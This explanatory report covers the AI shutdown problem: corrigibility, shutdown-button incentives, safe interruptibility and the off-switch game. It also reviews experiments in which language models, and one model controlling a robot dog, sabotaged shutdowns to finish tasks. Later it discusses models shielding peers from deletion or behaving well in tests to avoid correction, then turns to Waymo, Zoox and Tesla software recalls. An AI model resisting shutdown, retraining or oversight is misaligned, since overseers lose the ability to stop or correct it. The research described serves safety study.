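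Suppose a humanoid in a shop has the objective of filling as many shelves as it can between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. It fills 50 an hour, so it would fill 400 if it worked all day but only 150 if staff switched it off at noon. A planner that compares only those totals would avoid the shutdown whenever the robot could still fill more than 150 shelves by doing so, for example by keeping away from the employee with the remote control. The same would be true if the objective were to sort parcels or wash dishes.

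Staying switched on helps with many different final goals, so researchers call it an instrumental goal. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes such tendencies as drives that will be present in any sufficiently advanced AI system "unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk of the same name, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a chess-playing robot, which would try to stop people from unplugging it because it can't win games while it is off. By the same reasoning, it would protect its goal, because it would win fewer chess games if somebody reprogrammed it to prefer draughts.

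When many copies of a system are running, as in a fleet, the loss of one matters less, according to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), although each copy would usually still preserve itself because it can be surest of its own goal. How much a machine loses by stopping also depends on what its objective counts. A taxi that scored the whole fleet's trips would lose little, since another car could take its passengers, but one that scored only its own trips would lose all of them.

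Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the argument treats a machine as if it had a single goal. A machine may also give weight to what people want, and that can outweigh the benefit of staying on. If the shop robot's objective subtracted 300 points for ignoring a staff order, the robot would gain 250 points and lose 300 by ignoring the noon order, so it would stop. If 350 shelves were at stake, the same penalty would be too small to make it stop. Whether a goal-directed machine resists being stopped therefore depends on its goals and their weights, which can't be inferred from the claim that most goals favour staying on.

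### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out what an AI agent, a system that chooses its own actions, would have to do to accept correction. It must let its programmers stop or change it, and must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair its safety mechanisms when they break, or at least report the fault. Any new system it builds must also be open to correction.

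Soares and colleagues reject the idea of penalizing an agent for blocking its shutdown button, because the agent would still have a reason to search for a way around the button that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

Another approach is to reward the agent for shutting down when somebody presses the button, but the size of the reward is critical. For example, normal work might be worth 100 points, with a 10% chance that somebody presses the button. The agent can give up 2 points to either prevent the press or guarantee it.

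| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent the press | Cause the press | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92 | 98 | 18 | Prevent it |
| 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 | Leave it alone |
| 150 | 105 | 98 | 148 | Cause it |

An agent rewarded for being shut down might resist if the reward is too small, or behave badly on purpose to get shut down if the reward is too large. A method called utility indifference avoids both problems by continually adjusting the reward to match what the agent expects to gain from carrying on.

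Soares and colleagues found that compensating an agent for being shut down creates new problems. Suppose the agent writes the control software for a building site's heavy machinery, and making the machines obey a stop signal takes extra work. The agent won't do any of that work, because it receives full compensation in a shutdown whether or not the machines stop.

The compensation can also encourage pointless shutdowns. Suppose the agent earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, an average of 5. It could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then go unpressed only on heads. Because the compensation is based on the cases without a press, the agent would expect 10 points however the coin landed. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem remained wide open.

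Thorstad discusses a newer attempt by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in small grid games to collect as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, while remaining neutral about how long the game lasted. Such an agent has no reason to prolong its operation. Thorstad objects that prolonging it is often useful. If pressing a button delays the end of the game and gives access to more coins, the neutral agent presses it only some of the time, however many coins it could gain. A delivery robot with the same neutrality might not charge its battery.

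### What a robot can learn from stops

A robot can also learn to avoid stops without planning to. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, staff have to switch the robot off and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Going out is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors and avoid the more important job, although the staff only wanted to keep it dry.

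Orseau and Armstrong call a learning system safely interruptible if stops don't distort what it eventually learns. They first change how the stop works, so that it temporarily replaces the robot's choice of action instead of appearing as an event in its surroundings. The effect then depends on how the robot learns. Two standard methods estimate the value Q of each action, and they differ in what they add to the immediate reward r:

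- Q-learning adds γ max Q(s′, a′), the discounted value of the best action available next.
- Sarsa adds γ Q(s′, a′), the discounted value of the action the robot actually takes next.

At the warehouse door, the robot's best next action is to fetch a box, which is worth 1, but half the time the stop makes it turn back, which is worth 0. Ignoring the discount, Q-learning gives going to the door a value of 1 because it counts only the best next action, so the robot goes out. Sarsa gives it a value of 0.5 because it learns from the actions the robot actually takes, so the robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple change to Sarsa removes this bias.

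Their guarantee holds only if each stop has some chance of failing, though that chance shrinks towards zero as the robot learns. If a stop always worked in some situation, the robot might never find out what would have happened there without it. A stop that can fail is acceptable in a simulator, but hardly for a 90 kg robot among people.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments, points out that policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible by default either. These methods directly make high-scoring actions more likely, and engineers often use them to train walking robots. The training mostly happens in simulation, where nobody needs to press a stop button, but the problem could appear if the robots kept learning at work.

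When several machines are learning, one can learn to prevent people from stopping another. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two imaginary self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind in case it hits him. Bob's car gets more reward for arriving sooner, so it learns to follow too closely. Adam then no longer dares to brake, even when there is snow on the road, although his brakes still work.

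This can happen even if neither car has any concept of being stopped. It can also happen if each car has a learning method that would be safely interruptible on its own, because Bob's car learns from interruptions to Adam's. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that the cars can avoid the bias if they recognise interruptions and don't learn from the affected experience. This thought experiment is about cars that learn continuously, but a maker could introduce a similar habit by training each new release to reduce driver takeovers.

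### The off-switch game

A different approach is to make the robot uncertain about what people want, so that a press of the off switch gives it useful information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can act at once and bypass human control, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but doesn't know exactly what that is.

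Take a household robot that finds a jar of sour-smelling dough in the fridge. If the dough is spoiled, throwing it out is worth 10 points. If it is the owner's sourdough starter, throwing it out costs 20. The robot puts the chance that it is spoiled at 0.6, so acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.

Switching itself off is worth 0 to the robot. If it asks first, an owner who never makes mistakes will let it throw out spoiled dough but stop it from throwing out the starter, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot like this never gains by disabling its off switch if the person overseeing it is perfectly rational.

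People make mistakes, though. The next table compares an owner who never gives the wrong answer with one who gives it 10% of the time, regardless of which answer is correct.

| Robot's confidence that the dough is spoiled | Owner's error rate | Act at once | Switch off | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.60 | 10% | −2 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 0.95 | 0% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 8.5 | 0 | 8.45 |
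| 0.99 | 10% | 9.7 | 0 | 8.89 |

At an error rate of 10%, the robot switches from asking to acting when its confidence passes about 0.947, so at 0.95 acting at once is slightly better than asking. As the robot's confidence rises, it has less reason to ask, because the owner is less likely to catch a mistake and more likely to block a good action.

This is the right choice only if the confidence is justified. If an update raised the robot's estimate from 0.6 to 0.95 without making it better at recognising dough, the robot would stop asking and lose 2 points on average, when asking would have gained it 4.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, while one with too little confidence will be ineffective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, in a game where people don't always choose well, the robot leaves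 its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

A machine shouldn't always defer to the person trying to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't let the child switch it off. A maker would have to decide whose stop orders count, and a robot that could judge this for itself might also decide that a tired night-shift worker's orders should be ignored.

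Soares and colleagues had already criticised the reliance on uncertainty. They imagine an agent that aims to maximise people's internal satisfaction but is unsure what provides it. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain about the answer but not about the flawed method its programmers gave it for finding the answer. The off-switch game avoids this problem by assuming that the robot aims at what is good for the person, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

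### A robot dog and thirteen language models

In February 2026, Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, published *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, which describes an experiment with a physical robot dog. A language model controlled the dog by sending it movement commands, using images from its camera. The task was to patrol a room. Pressing a large red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down at its next action.

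After seeing a person press the button, the model interfered with the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. With only ten physical trials, the true rate on the robot could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Explicitly telling the model to allow the shutdown made interference less common but didn't eliminate it in simulation.

The robot dog experiment followed a much larger study of language models without bodies. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) describes more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model worked through simple maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted how often the models subverted the shutdown mechanism to finish the task.

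The models differed greatly. According to Thorstad, the three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when nobody had told them to allow it. When the user's message told them to allow it, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

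Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that a model receives before any user's request. Some models resisted in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction. The system prompt result matters more for robots than the overall rates do, because a humanoid's maker would naturally put a rule about stopping there, and the owner's tasks would arrive later as user messages.

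### Self-preservation or unclear instructions?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies why models behave as they do, ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, reports the results of 1,000 episodes under each condition.

| Condition | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Warned of a possible shutdown and told to comply | 84% |
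| Told that shutdown took precedence, and how to comply | 100% |
| As above, and told that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown request came only after the task was finished | 100% |

The team counted any response except immediately asking for the next problem as non-compliance, including attempts to save results or submit answers early. Gemini's 7% compliance rate therefore doesn't mean that it sabotaged the other 93% of shutdowns. Palisade counted only successful sabotage.

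The team concluded that Gemini was trying to finish the maths and didn't know which instruction took priority. In its written reasoning, Gemini suggested that the shutdown might be part of a puzzle. It did so in 33% of the non-compliant episodes without a warning, and in 89% of the smaller number with one. The same clarified instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, over 500 samples.

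BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small independent check. A participant ran Palisade's test on o4-mini 100 times and found resistance in about 15% of runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's own results. With wording based on DeepMind's, resistance fell to zero. The check supported both earlier results, but on only one model. All the models named here date from 2025, and newer planners may behave differently.

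Even after a perfect score in 1,000 episodes, the true rate of non-compliance could be as high as 0.3%, by the rule of three. If 10,000 robots each received one stop order a day, up to 30 orders a day might not take effect at once. That estimate assumes that real orders would be as clear as the ones in the test. The team doesn't claim they would be, and it expects that resistance could reappear in a modified setting.

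Critics commenting on DeepMind's post accept its data but not its conclusion. One argues that a model which blocks a shutdown to finish its maths is already following the logic of instrumental goals. Explicit instructions can override that reasoning one case at a time, but developers can't list every harmful shortcut in advance. He expects the reasoning to influence models more as developers train them on longer tasks.

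One of the researchers replies that the results fit a narrower explanation, in which shutdown happened to block one task. He argues that if people can set a model's goal in plain language, they can also give it a rule that takes priority over the goal. He would worry more about a goal that the model carried from one situation to another. The critic asks whether a general instruction to obey the user's intent would have prevented the resistance. The researcher concedes that it wouldn't have, because the model couldn't tell what the user intended in such a strange situation.

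That concession matters a great deal to a robot's owner, because work often involves situations the instructions don't cover, and an employee who presses the stop button rarely explains why. Another participant suggests testing a goal that comes from fine-tuning instead of a prompt, and a defender of the DeepMind interpretation expects stronger resistance in that case. A planner that its maker fine-tuned to finish warehouse jobs could be one example.

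Thorstad considers the evidence much too weak to support fears of catastrophe. Schlatter and colleagues tested a single task in which continuing harmed nobody, and one model accounted for most of the resistance that remained under clear instructions. He is right that this is weak evidence about whether a machine would resist a stop when human survival was at stake. But a failed stop can be serious without threatening humanity, and even Grok 4's remaining 2% resistance rate would be unacceptable for a stop button beside a robot arm.

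The experiments give good evidence that language models can treat being stopped as an obstacle to their task, and that clear instructions make this much rarer. They don't give good evidence of a general drive to survive, because trying to finish the task would explain the results just as well. The robot dog experiment shows that the behaviour can also occur in a physical machine, but not how common it would be in a commercial robot.

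### Which machines could resist?

An end-to-end driving model receives no information about its power supply or its next software release, and it has no output that could switch it back on. It doesn't represent its own shutdown. A car that fails to pull over for the police has probably misjudged the situation, and its behaviour is not evidence that it is resisting being stopped.

A language model can represent shutdown because it has learned from text about people switching machines off. As a robot's planner, it can read a shutdown warning, infer that the job will remain unfinished and choose another step.

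| System | Represents its own shutdown? | How it could come to avoid stops |
|---|---|---|
| Driving policy with fixed weights | No | By keeping a habit that training rewarded |
| Policy that learns from rewards in service | No | By learning to avoid places or situations where stops happen |
| Language-model planner | It can | By reasoning that a stop would prevent it from finishing its task |

Soares and colleagues note that it is easy to make simple agents shut down when somebody presses a button. It becomes harder when an agent can consider disabling the button or manipulating the people who use it. Makers can therefore avoid much of the problem by putting the stop where the planner can't access it, such as in a safety controller that cuts the motors' power whatever the planner outputs.

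This separation protects the button, but the planner could still influence a person's decision to press it. If it talks to staff, it could tell them that the robot has almost finished, or fail to mention a fault. The risk grows if makers rely on one model to supervise others. Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal I Can't Say That* (2026) discusses research by Potter and colleagues at Berkeley on models that protect other models from deletion, and warns that this could undermine oversight when AI systems audit each other. In a fleet, this would matter if a model decided which robots to take out of service.

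### Is resisting an update different from resisting a stop?

A stop interrupts the machine's work, while an update can change what it works towards. If the shop robot is stopped for an hour, it completes 50 fewer shelves on one day. An update that made it keep the aisles clear might mean 50 fewer shelves every day from then on. Judged by the robot's present objective, that update would be far worse than the stop.

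Other updates would score well under the robot's present objective, such as new software that improved its grip so that it could fill 440 shelves a day. A machine that judged updates this way would accept the ones that helped it pursue its goal and oppose the ones that corrected the goal. It would install many improvements without trouble, so people might discover the resistance only after they had found a serious mistake in its objective.

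A fleet update also gives a goal-directed robot more reason to resist than being stopped on its own does. If staff stop one robot, thousands of others can keep pursuing the same goal, but a new release replaces that goal in all of them.

Resistance to retraining could also be harder to notice than resistance to a stop, which happens while a person is trying to switch the robot off. Makers decide whether to retrain a model partly from how it performs in tests, so a capable planner could in theory avoid correction by behaving well during them. Soares and colleagues mention an agent that follows its programmers' intended goal only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction. Gemini's remarks about puzzles show that a model can suspect it is being tested, but not that it would use the suspicion to protect its goal.

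The closest experimental evidence on updates is the DeepMind condition in which Gemini had information that a newer model would replace it and still complied every time. This is encouraging, but the instructions specified exactly what took precedence, and replacing a model differs from changing the goal of one that stays in service.

None of this applies when a separate installer replaces a frozen policy, but it could apply to robots that keep learning after deployment. If the update gate that Nguyen and colleagues propose scored each update by how well it would help the robot achieve its current objective, the gate would reject updates that corrected that objective. The maker would therefore need to keep authority over the objective outside the robot.

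## Do corrective updates reach the fleet, and do they work?

The speed of a correction depends on people and procedures, because today's driverless cars don't resist new software. Somebody must notice a pattern in the cars' behaviour, and engineers must find its cause. The operator may restrict the cars in the meantime. Engineers then write and test a fix, install it, and check whether the behaviour has changed. Over-the-air updates mainly speed up installation.

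### The release that sent cars past school buses

In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that could drive past a stopped school bus. Waymo traces the fault to one software release, dated 20 August 2025, which it deployed broadly in mid-September. The cars already had features that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After the change, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and make it drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

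A new prediction was enough to cause this regression, even without a change to Waymo's rule about school buses. It led the software to wrongly rank an older rule about giving way above waiting for the bus. The remedy prevents that ranking, which confirms that the two aims were in conflict.

The first known event was on 22 September, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h), then passed a bus whose stop arm was still out. Waymo found it through its own monitoring. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an event in Atlanta on the same date, possibly the same one, in which a car drove around the front of a bus near children getting off. The agency learned of it from a media report and opened an inquiry on 17 October. NHTSA thought earlier incidents were very likely, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. If Waymo is right about the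 release, though, most of the earlier miles were on software without this fault.

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, while analysing a rise in school-bus events. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to send out a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November. The correction took 56 days from the first known event. Waymo spent the first 38 days finding the cause, writing the change and deciding to release it, the next six validating it and the last 12 installing it. The filing lists no restriction in the meantime, such as keeping cars off school routes while buses were running.

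Waymo links 12 citations to the fault, dated from 25 September to 14 November. The last came during the rollout, and the filing doesn't show whether that car already had the hotfix. At the earlier rate, Waymo would have received five or six more citations between the end of the rollout and its filing on 10 December, or about four allowing for the Thanksgiving holiday. It reported none, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time if four were expected. This is fairly good evidence that the hotfix corrected this particular behaviour, provided that Waymo correctly identified which citations involved the fault and none arrived too late for the filing.

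It is weaker evidence that the cars had stopped passing school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 20 illegal passes in the school year, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). That is eight more than the total number of citations Waymo linked to the fault. Some of the passes may have happened before the August release spread through the fleet, and others may have had a different cause, such as a car failing to recognise the flashing lights.

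In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the school district complained that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". The district also described a recording of a Waymo car passing a bus while a student was still in the road. The letter was already on NHTSA's website when Waymo announced that it planned a recall, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. In January 2026, after the district had reported more cases of Waymo cars passing school buses, the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, opened its own inquiry.

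### A flood restriction that relied on warnings

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio and ended up in a creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI (2026). Waymo restricted its fleet on the day of the incident, before it had a remedy, and decided on 24 April to recall 3,791 vehicles.

Waymo's chronology begins with that event, but WPXI reports that another empty Waymo had to be pulled out of high water in the same city on 4 April. If both cars had the same fault, Waymo had its first warning 16 days before it acted.

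The filing published by NHTSA covers software going back to March 2022, so the problem doesn't seem to come from a single release. The cars had probably never handled deep water reliably on faster roads.

The restriction changed only maps and weather limits, so the cars' response to deep water stayed the same. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required an amended report describing that remedy. No such report appears to be on the public record.

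The restriction soon failed to keep cars out of floodwater. In early May, a Waymo stalled in water in Austin while human drivers passed it in the next lane, according to Traffic Technology Today. On 20 May, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued any flash-flood alert. Waymo's own triggers hadn't taken effect either, the company said in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

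One passenger's car got stuck three times during a single ride that day, according to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). It first drove into a flooded church car park while trying to pull over for safety. It then entered a flooded road at normal speed, and later took the more deeply flooded of two lanes under a bridge. A customer service agent had to reverse it out twice.

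Waymo's recall describes a fault on higher-speed roads, which doesn't cover a church car park. The company may therefore have defined the problem too narrowly, as well as relying on warnings that came too late. A restriction based on weather also wouldn't help with a flood that had another cause, such as a burst water main. AJC asked Waymo how a car would respond to a flood like that, and Waymo did not answer.

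By 25 May, Waymo had suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin, partly because of forecasts of more rain, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Suspending service protects passengers whatever the cause of the fault, but it leaves them without a ride.

In May, Waymo also promised more software updates for flooding. It is unclear whether the cars that got stuck in the San Francisco storm of 18 November had received those updates.

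### One car in the smoke

Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, had only 105 vehicles to correct. On 20 June 2026, one of them drove without passengers into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, with no cones around it. It braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed under the guidance of a remote operator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox decided on 7 July to recall the software, then introduced extra measures to keep its vehicles away from fires. It released an update to the fleet on 15 July.

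The week before Zoox announced the recall, the top US road-safety official warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). Zoox found no other such event in its records.

With only one event, it's hard to check whether the remedy works. The recalled software had been on the road for 58 days when the car encountered the smoke. If such events happen once every 58 days on average, there is a 37% chance of none in the next 58 days even if the update did nothing. By the rule of three, Zoox would need about 174 days without another event to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. It could test the update in simulation much sooner, but only against the kinds of smoke its engineers thought to include.

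The next table counts days from the first event in each filing.

| | School buses (Waymo) | Flooded roads (Waymo) | Smoke (Zoox) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First event listed | 22 September 2025 | 20 April 2026 | 20 June 2026 |
| Interim restriction | None listed | Same day | After the decision on day 17 |
| Decision to recall | Day 71 | Day 4 | Day 17 |
| Corrected software on the fleet | Day 56 | Still in development when Waymo filed | Day 25 |
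| Evidence since then | No linked citation after day 53, as of the filing | Cars stuck again in May and November | None in the filing |

The date of a recall is a poor measure of how quickly the maker acted. Waymo decided on the school-bus recall 15 days after the last car had received the hotfix. An earlier Waymo recall, in May 2025, covered 1,212 vehicles with software older than a release from the previous November, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). In the flooded-road case, the recall came before the remedy. Fast restrictions can also fail to stop a fault. In May 2026, seven Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones after the company had taken its first measures to prevent this.

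### Reaching two million Teslas

Waymo and Zoox own their cars, but Tesla has to update cars that belong to other people. Its recall 23V-838, filed on 12 December 2023, covered 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot. Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to stop drivers from misusing it. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows how many cars had received the remedy by the time of each report.

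| Tesla's report | Cars remedied | Share without the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 1,821,966 | 10.3% |
| July 2024 | 1,917,593 | 5.6% |
| October 2024 | 1,982,431 | 2.4% |
| January 2025 | 1,993,517 | 1.9% |
| January 2026 | 2,007,492 | 1.2% |

Tesla updated almost nine in ten cars within five months. Progress then slowed, and only 1,858 more cars got the update between the last two reports. At that rate, the remaining 23,728 cars (1.2%) would take over three years. But many of them may no longer be on the road. Tesla reported none of the two million cars as scrapped, stolen or exported over two years, which is hard to believe, so the share still driving without the update is probably below 1.2%.

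Diagnosing the problem had taken far longer than installing the fix. NHTSA opened its inquiry into Autopilot in August 2021 and moved it to a more thorough stage in June 2022, according to Claims Journal's *US Agency Seeks Updated Responses from Tesla in Autopilot Probe* (2023). Tesla filed the recall 28 months after the inquiry began. Some of that time must have been spent gathering records and arguing about them, and a faster update system wouldn't shorten that work.

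### Crashes in cars that had the remedy

A car counts as remedied once it has the software, whether or not the software prevents crashes. On 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether Tesla's remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes, and its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, sorts them into three types. In nine, the car hit something in its path. In six, it lost control on a slippery surface. In the other five, the driver had accidentally turned off the automatic steering, but the cruise control kept running.

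The remedy had five parts:

- an option to start Autopilot with a single pull of the control stalk;
- stricter attention checks near traffic controls away from highways;
- closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot starts;
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention;
- larger and higher warnings on the screens of Model 3 and Model Y cars.

The single-pull option addresses accidental steering overrides. When it is on, turning the wheel switches off both automated steering and cruise control, and the car slows enough for the driver to notice. The option was off by default in cars that received the remedy over the air. Drivers had to turn it on in a menu, and could switch it off again even while driving. A car could therefore count as remedied with the option off.

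NHTSA also tested the warnings with the camera obscured and found that the update had not changed when they began. The result may not apply when the camera has a clear view. Tesla had meanwhile changed the sensitivity of the checks that follow activation. NHTSA asked why, since a later update can weaken an earlier remedy.

The 20 crashes don't show that the remedy failed, because the crash rate also depends on how far the remedied cars drove. At the old rate, cars driving that distance might have had 40 such crashes, in which case the risk halved, or only ten, in which case it doubled. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy, which would allow it to compare the crash rates. The agency doesn't appear to have published a conclusion or closed the inquiry.

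### An update that the regulator couldn't trace

Tesla's FSD relies on cameras, so it needs to detect when glare, fog or dust has obscured their view and warn the driver in time. Tesla took seven months to report a fatal crash on 28 November 2023 to the regulator, and began developing a better version of the detection system the next day. Nearly 21 months later, in March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

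NHTSA had identified nine crashes. It said that, by Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of them if it had been installed. Newsday (2026) reports the stronger claim that these three would not have occurred with the update. NHTSA's wording leaves open whether an earlier warning would have prevented the crashes, made them less severe or come too late to help. On either account, Tesla didn't expect the update to change the other six.

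Three in nine isn't a reliable success rate, though. Tesla told NHTSA that it couldn't identify crashes consistently because of limits in how it stored and labelled its data, so some may not have been counted. In Tesla's responses, NHTSA also found additional crashes, in which FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. An earlier warning would have given those drivers more time but would not have made the software detect the vehicle.

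On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million cars. Investigators take this step when they decide that a preliminary inquiry isn't enough, according to Marquette (2026), in *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*. NHTSA planned to find out which cars had the update, which could take it and how well it worked. No recall or closing decision appears to have followed.

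### How much does fast installation help?

Faster installation would have only slightly reduced the time that cars ran the software with the school-bus fault. If Waymo installed the hotfix evenly over the 12 days, the average car ran the faulty software for about 50 days after the first known event. Updating every car on the first day of the rollout would have reduced that to 44 days. Halving the 38 days that Waymo needed to reach a decision would have reduced it to 31 days with the same rollout.

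A hotfix is also a new release and may introduce faults of its own. The August release led to only about one citation per 1.2 million miles, so a one-week trial on 40 cars would probably have produced none. Waymo could have found more events by watching how its cars behaved around buses, but only if it had thought to look for the problem.

Acting quickly helps most when the maker already knows the cause of a problem, or can keep the machines away from the danger while it looks for the cause. Keeping them away can be hard, as the flooded-road case shows. Waymo restricted its cars within hours, but the restriction depended on how well Waymo could predict where water would collect.

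### Faults that software can't repair

A software update can't add missing hardware. Radar can detect objects through fog, but Tesla stopped using it in 2021 and no longer fits it to the cars it builds for FSD. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* says a recall could in theory reactivate the radar in older Teslas but wouldn't help camera-only cars. For those, Tesla could only improve how the software uses the cameras, make it warn the driver earlier, or stop FSD from working in fog. Disabling FSD in fog could prevent crashes, but owners would lose part of what they had paid for.

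Software updates have similar limits in humanoids. A download can't give an older Digit the on-board safety controller that Agility built into later ones. If a knee joint has worn loose, engineers may be able to compensate for a while by adjusting the balance software, but eventually someone has to replace the joint.

Very little is public about whether software remedies reach humanoids or work once they do. The clearest case is the security flaw in Unitree's robots. Unitree announced in September 2025 that most of the fixes were ready, but there appears to be no public count of the robots that installed them and no independent test of whether they work. Updates could well reach a smaller share of humanoids than of Tesla's cars, because a laboratory in the middle of an experiment has a good reason to put off an update that might break its own code.

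## Who has the power to correct a fleet?

Very few people can change what a whole fleet does, because the machines accept only software signed by the maker. A regulator who wants safer software, or an owner who wants the old version back, has to get it from the maker. Other parties can still stop or restrict machines, and some have legal power over the maker.

| Party | What it can do by itself | What it needs from others |
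|---|---|---|
| Maker | Read the machines' records, send or withdraw a release, impose limits | A connection, and the owner's cooperation if somebody else owns the machines |
| Fleet operator | Call machines in, change routes and hours, end the service | New software, unless it is also the maker |
| Owner | Switch a machine off, disconnect it, put off an update | Any change to the maker's software |
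| Remote staff | Advise, redirect or stop individual machines | A working connection |
| Police and firefighters | Close roads, direct traffic, use an override if the machine has one | Remote staff, if it has none |
| Regulator | Demand records, restrict a service, press for a recall | The maker's engineers, to write a remedy |
| Court | Enforce or block an order, award damages | Somebody to bring a case, and evidence |

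Waymo develops the driving software, runs the service and owns the cars, so it didn't need anyone's permission to restrict freeway trips the day after seven of its cars entered construction zones. A warehouse company with 50 humanoids can take them off the floor just as quickly, but if it wants them to stop sooner when people approach, it has to wait for the maker to change the software.

### What an owner can refuse

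American recall law requires carmakers to offer a free remedy for safety defects, but it doesn't require private owners to accept it. Britain uses insurance to put pressure on owners. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an insurer can exclude cover for an insured person's own losses if the crash happened because that person hadn't installed an update they should have known was critical for safety.

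California goes further for cars that can legally drive themselves. *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, bars manufacturers from letting a privately owned car drive itself on public roads until it has the updates the manufacturer has validated and released. Owners can still refuse an update, but then they have to drive the car themselves. The rule doesn't apply to Tesla's FSD (Supervised), because that system requires the driver to watch the road.

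A rule like this would have dealt with most of the slow final stage of Tesla's Autopilot recall, when thousands of cars went without the remedy for months. But it removes an owner's main defence against a bad update. If a new release brakes late for cyclists, an owner who notices can't go back to the old release and keep using the automation.

### What police and firefighters can order

A police officer who stops a driverless car has no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, California officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer instead. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains that the officer may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks the driving as dangerous.

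The notice carries no fine under the rules and is mainly useful as a record. One car passing a school bus looks like an isolated mistake, but a dozen notices from different streets would suggest a fault in the software release. The form doesn't require the software version, though the department can demand it afterwards.

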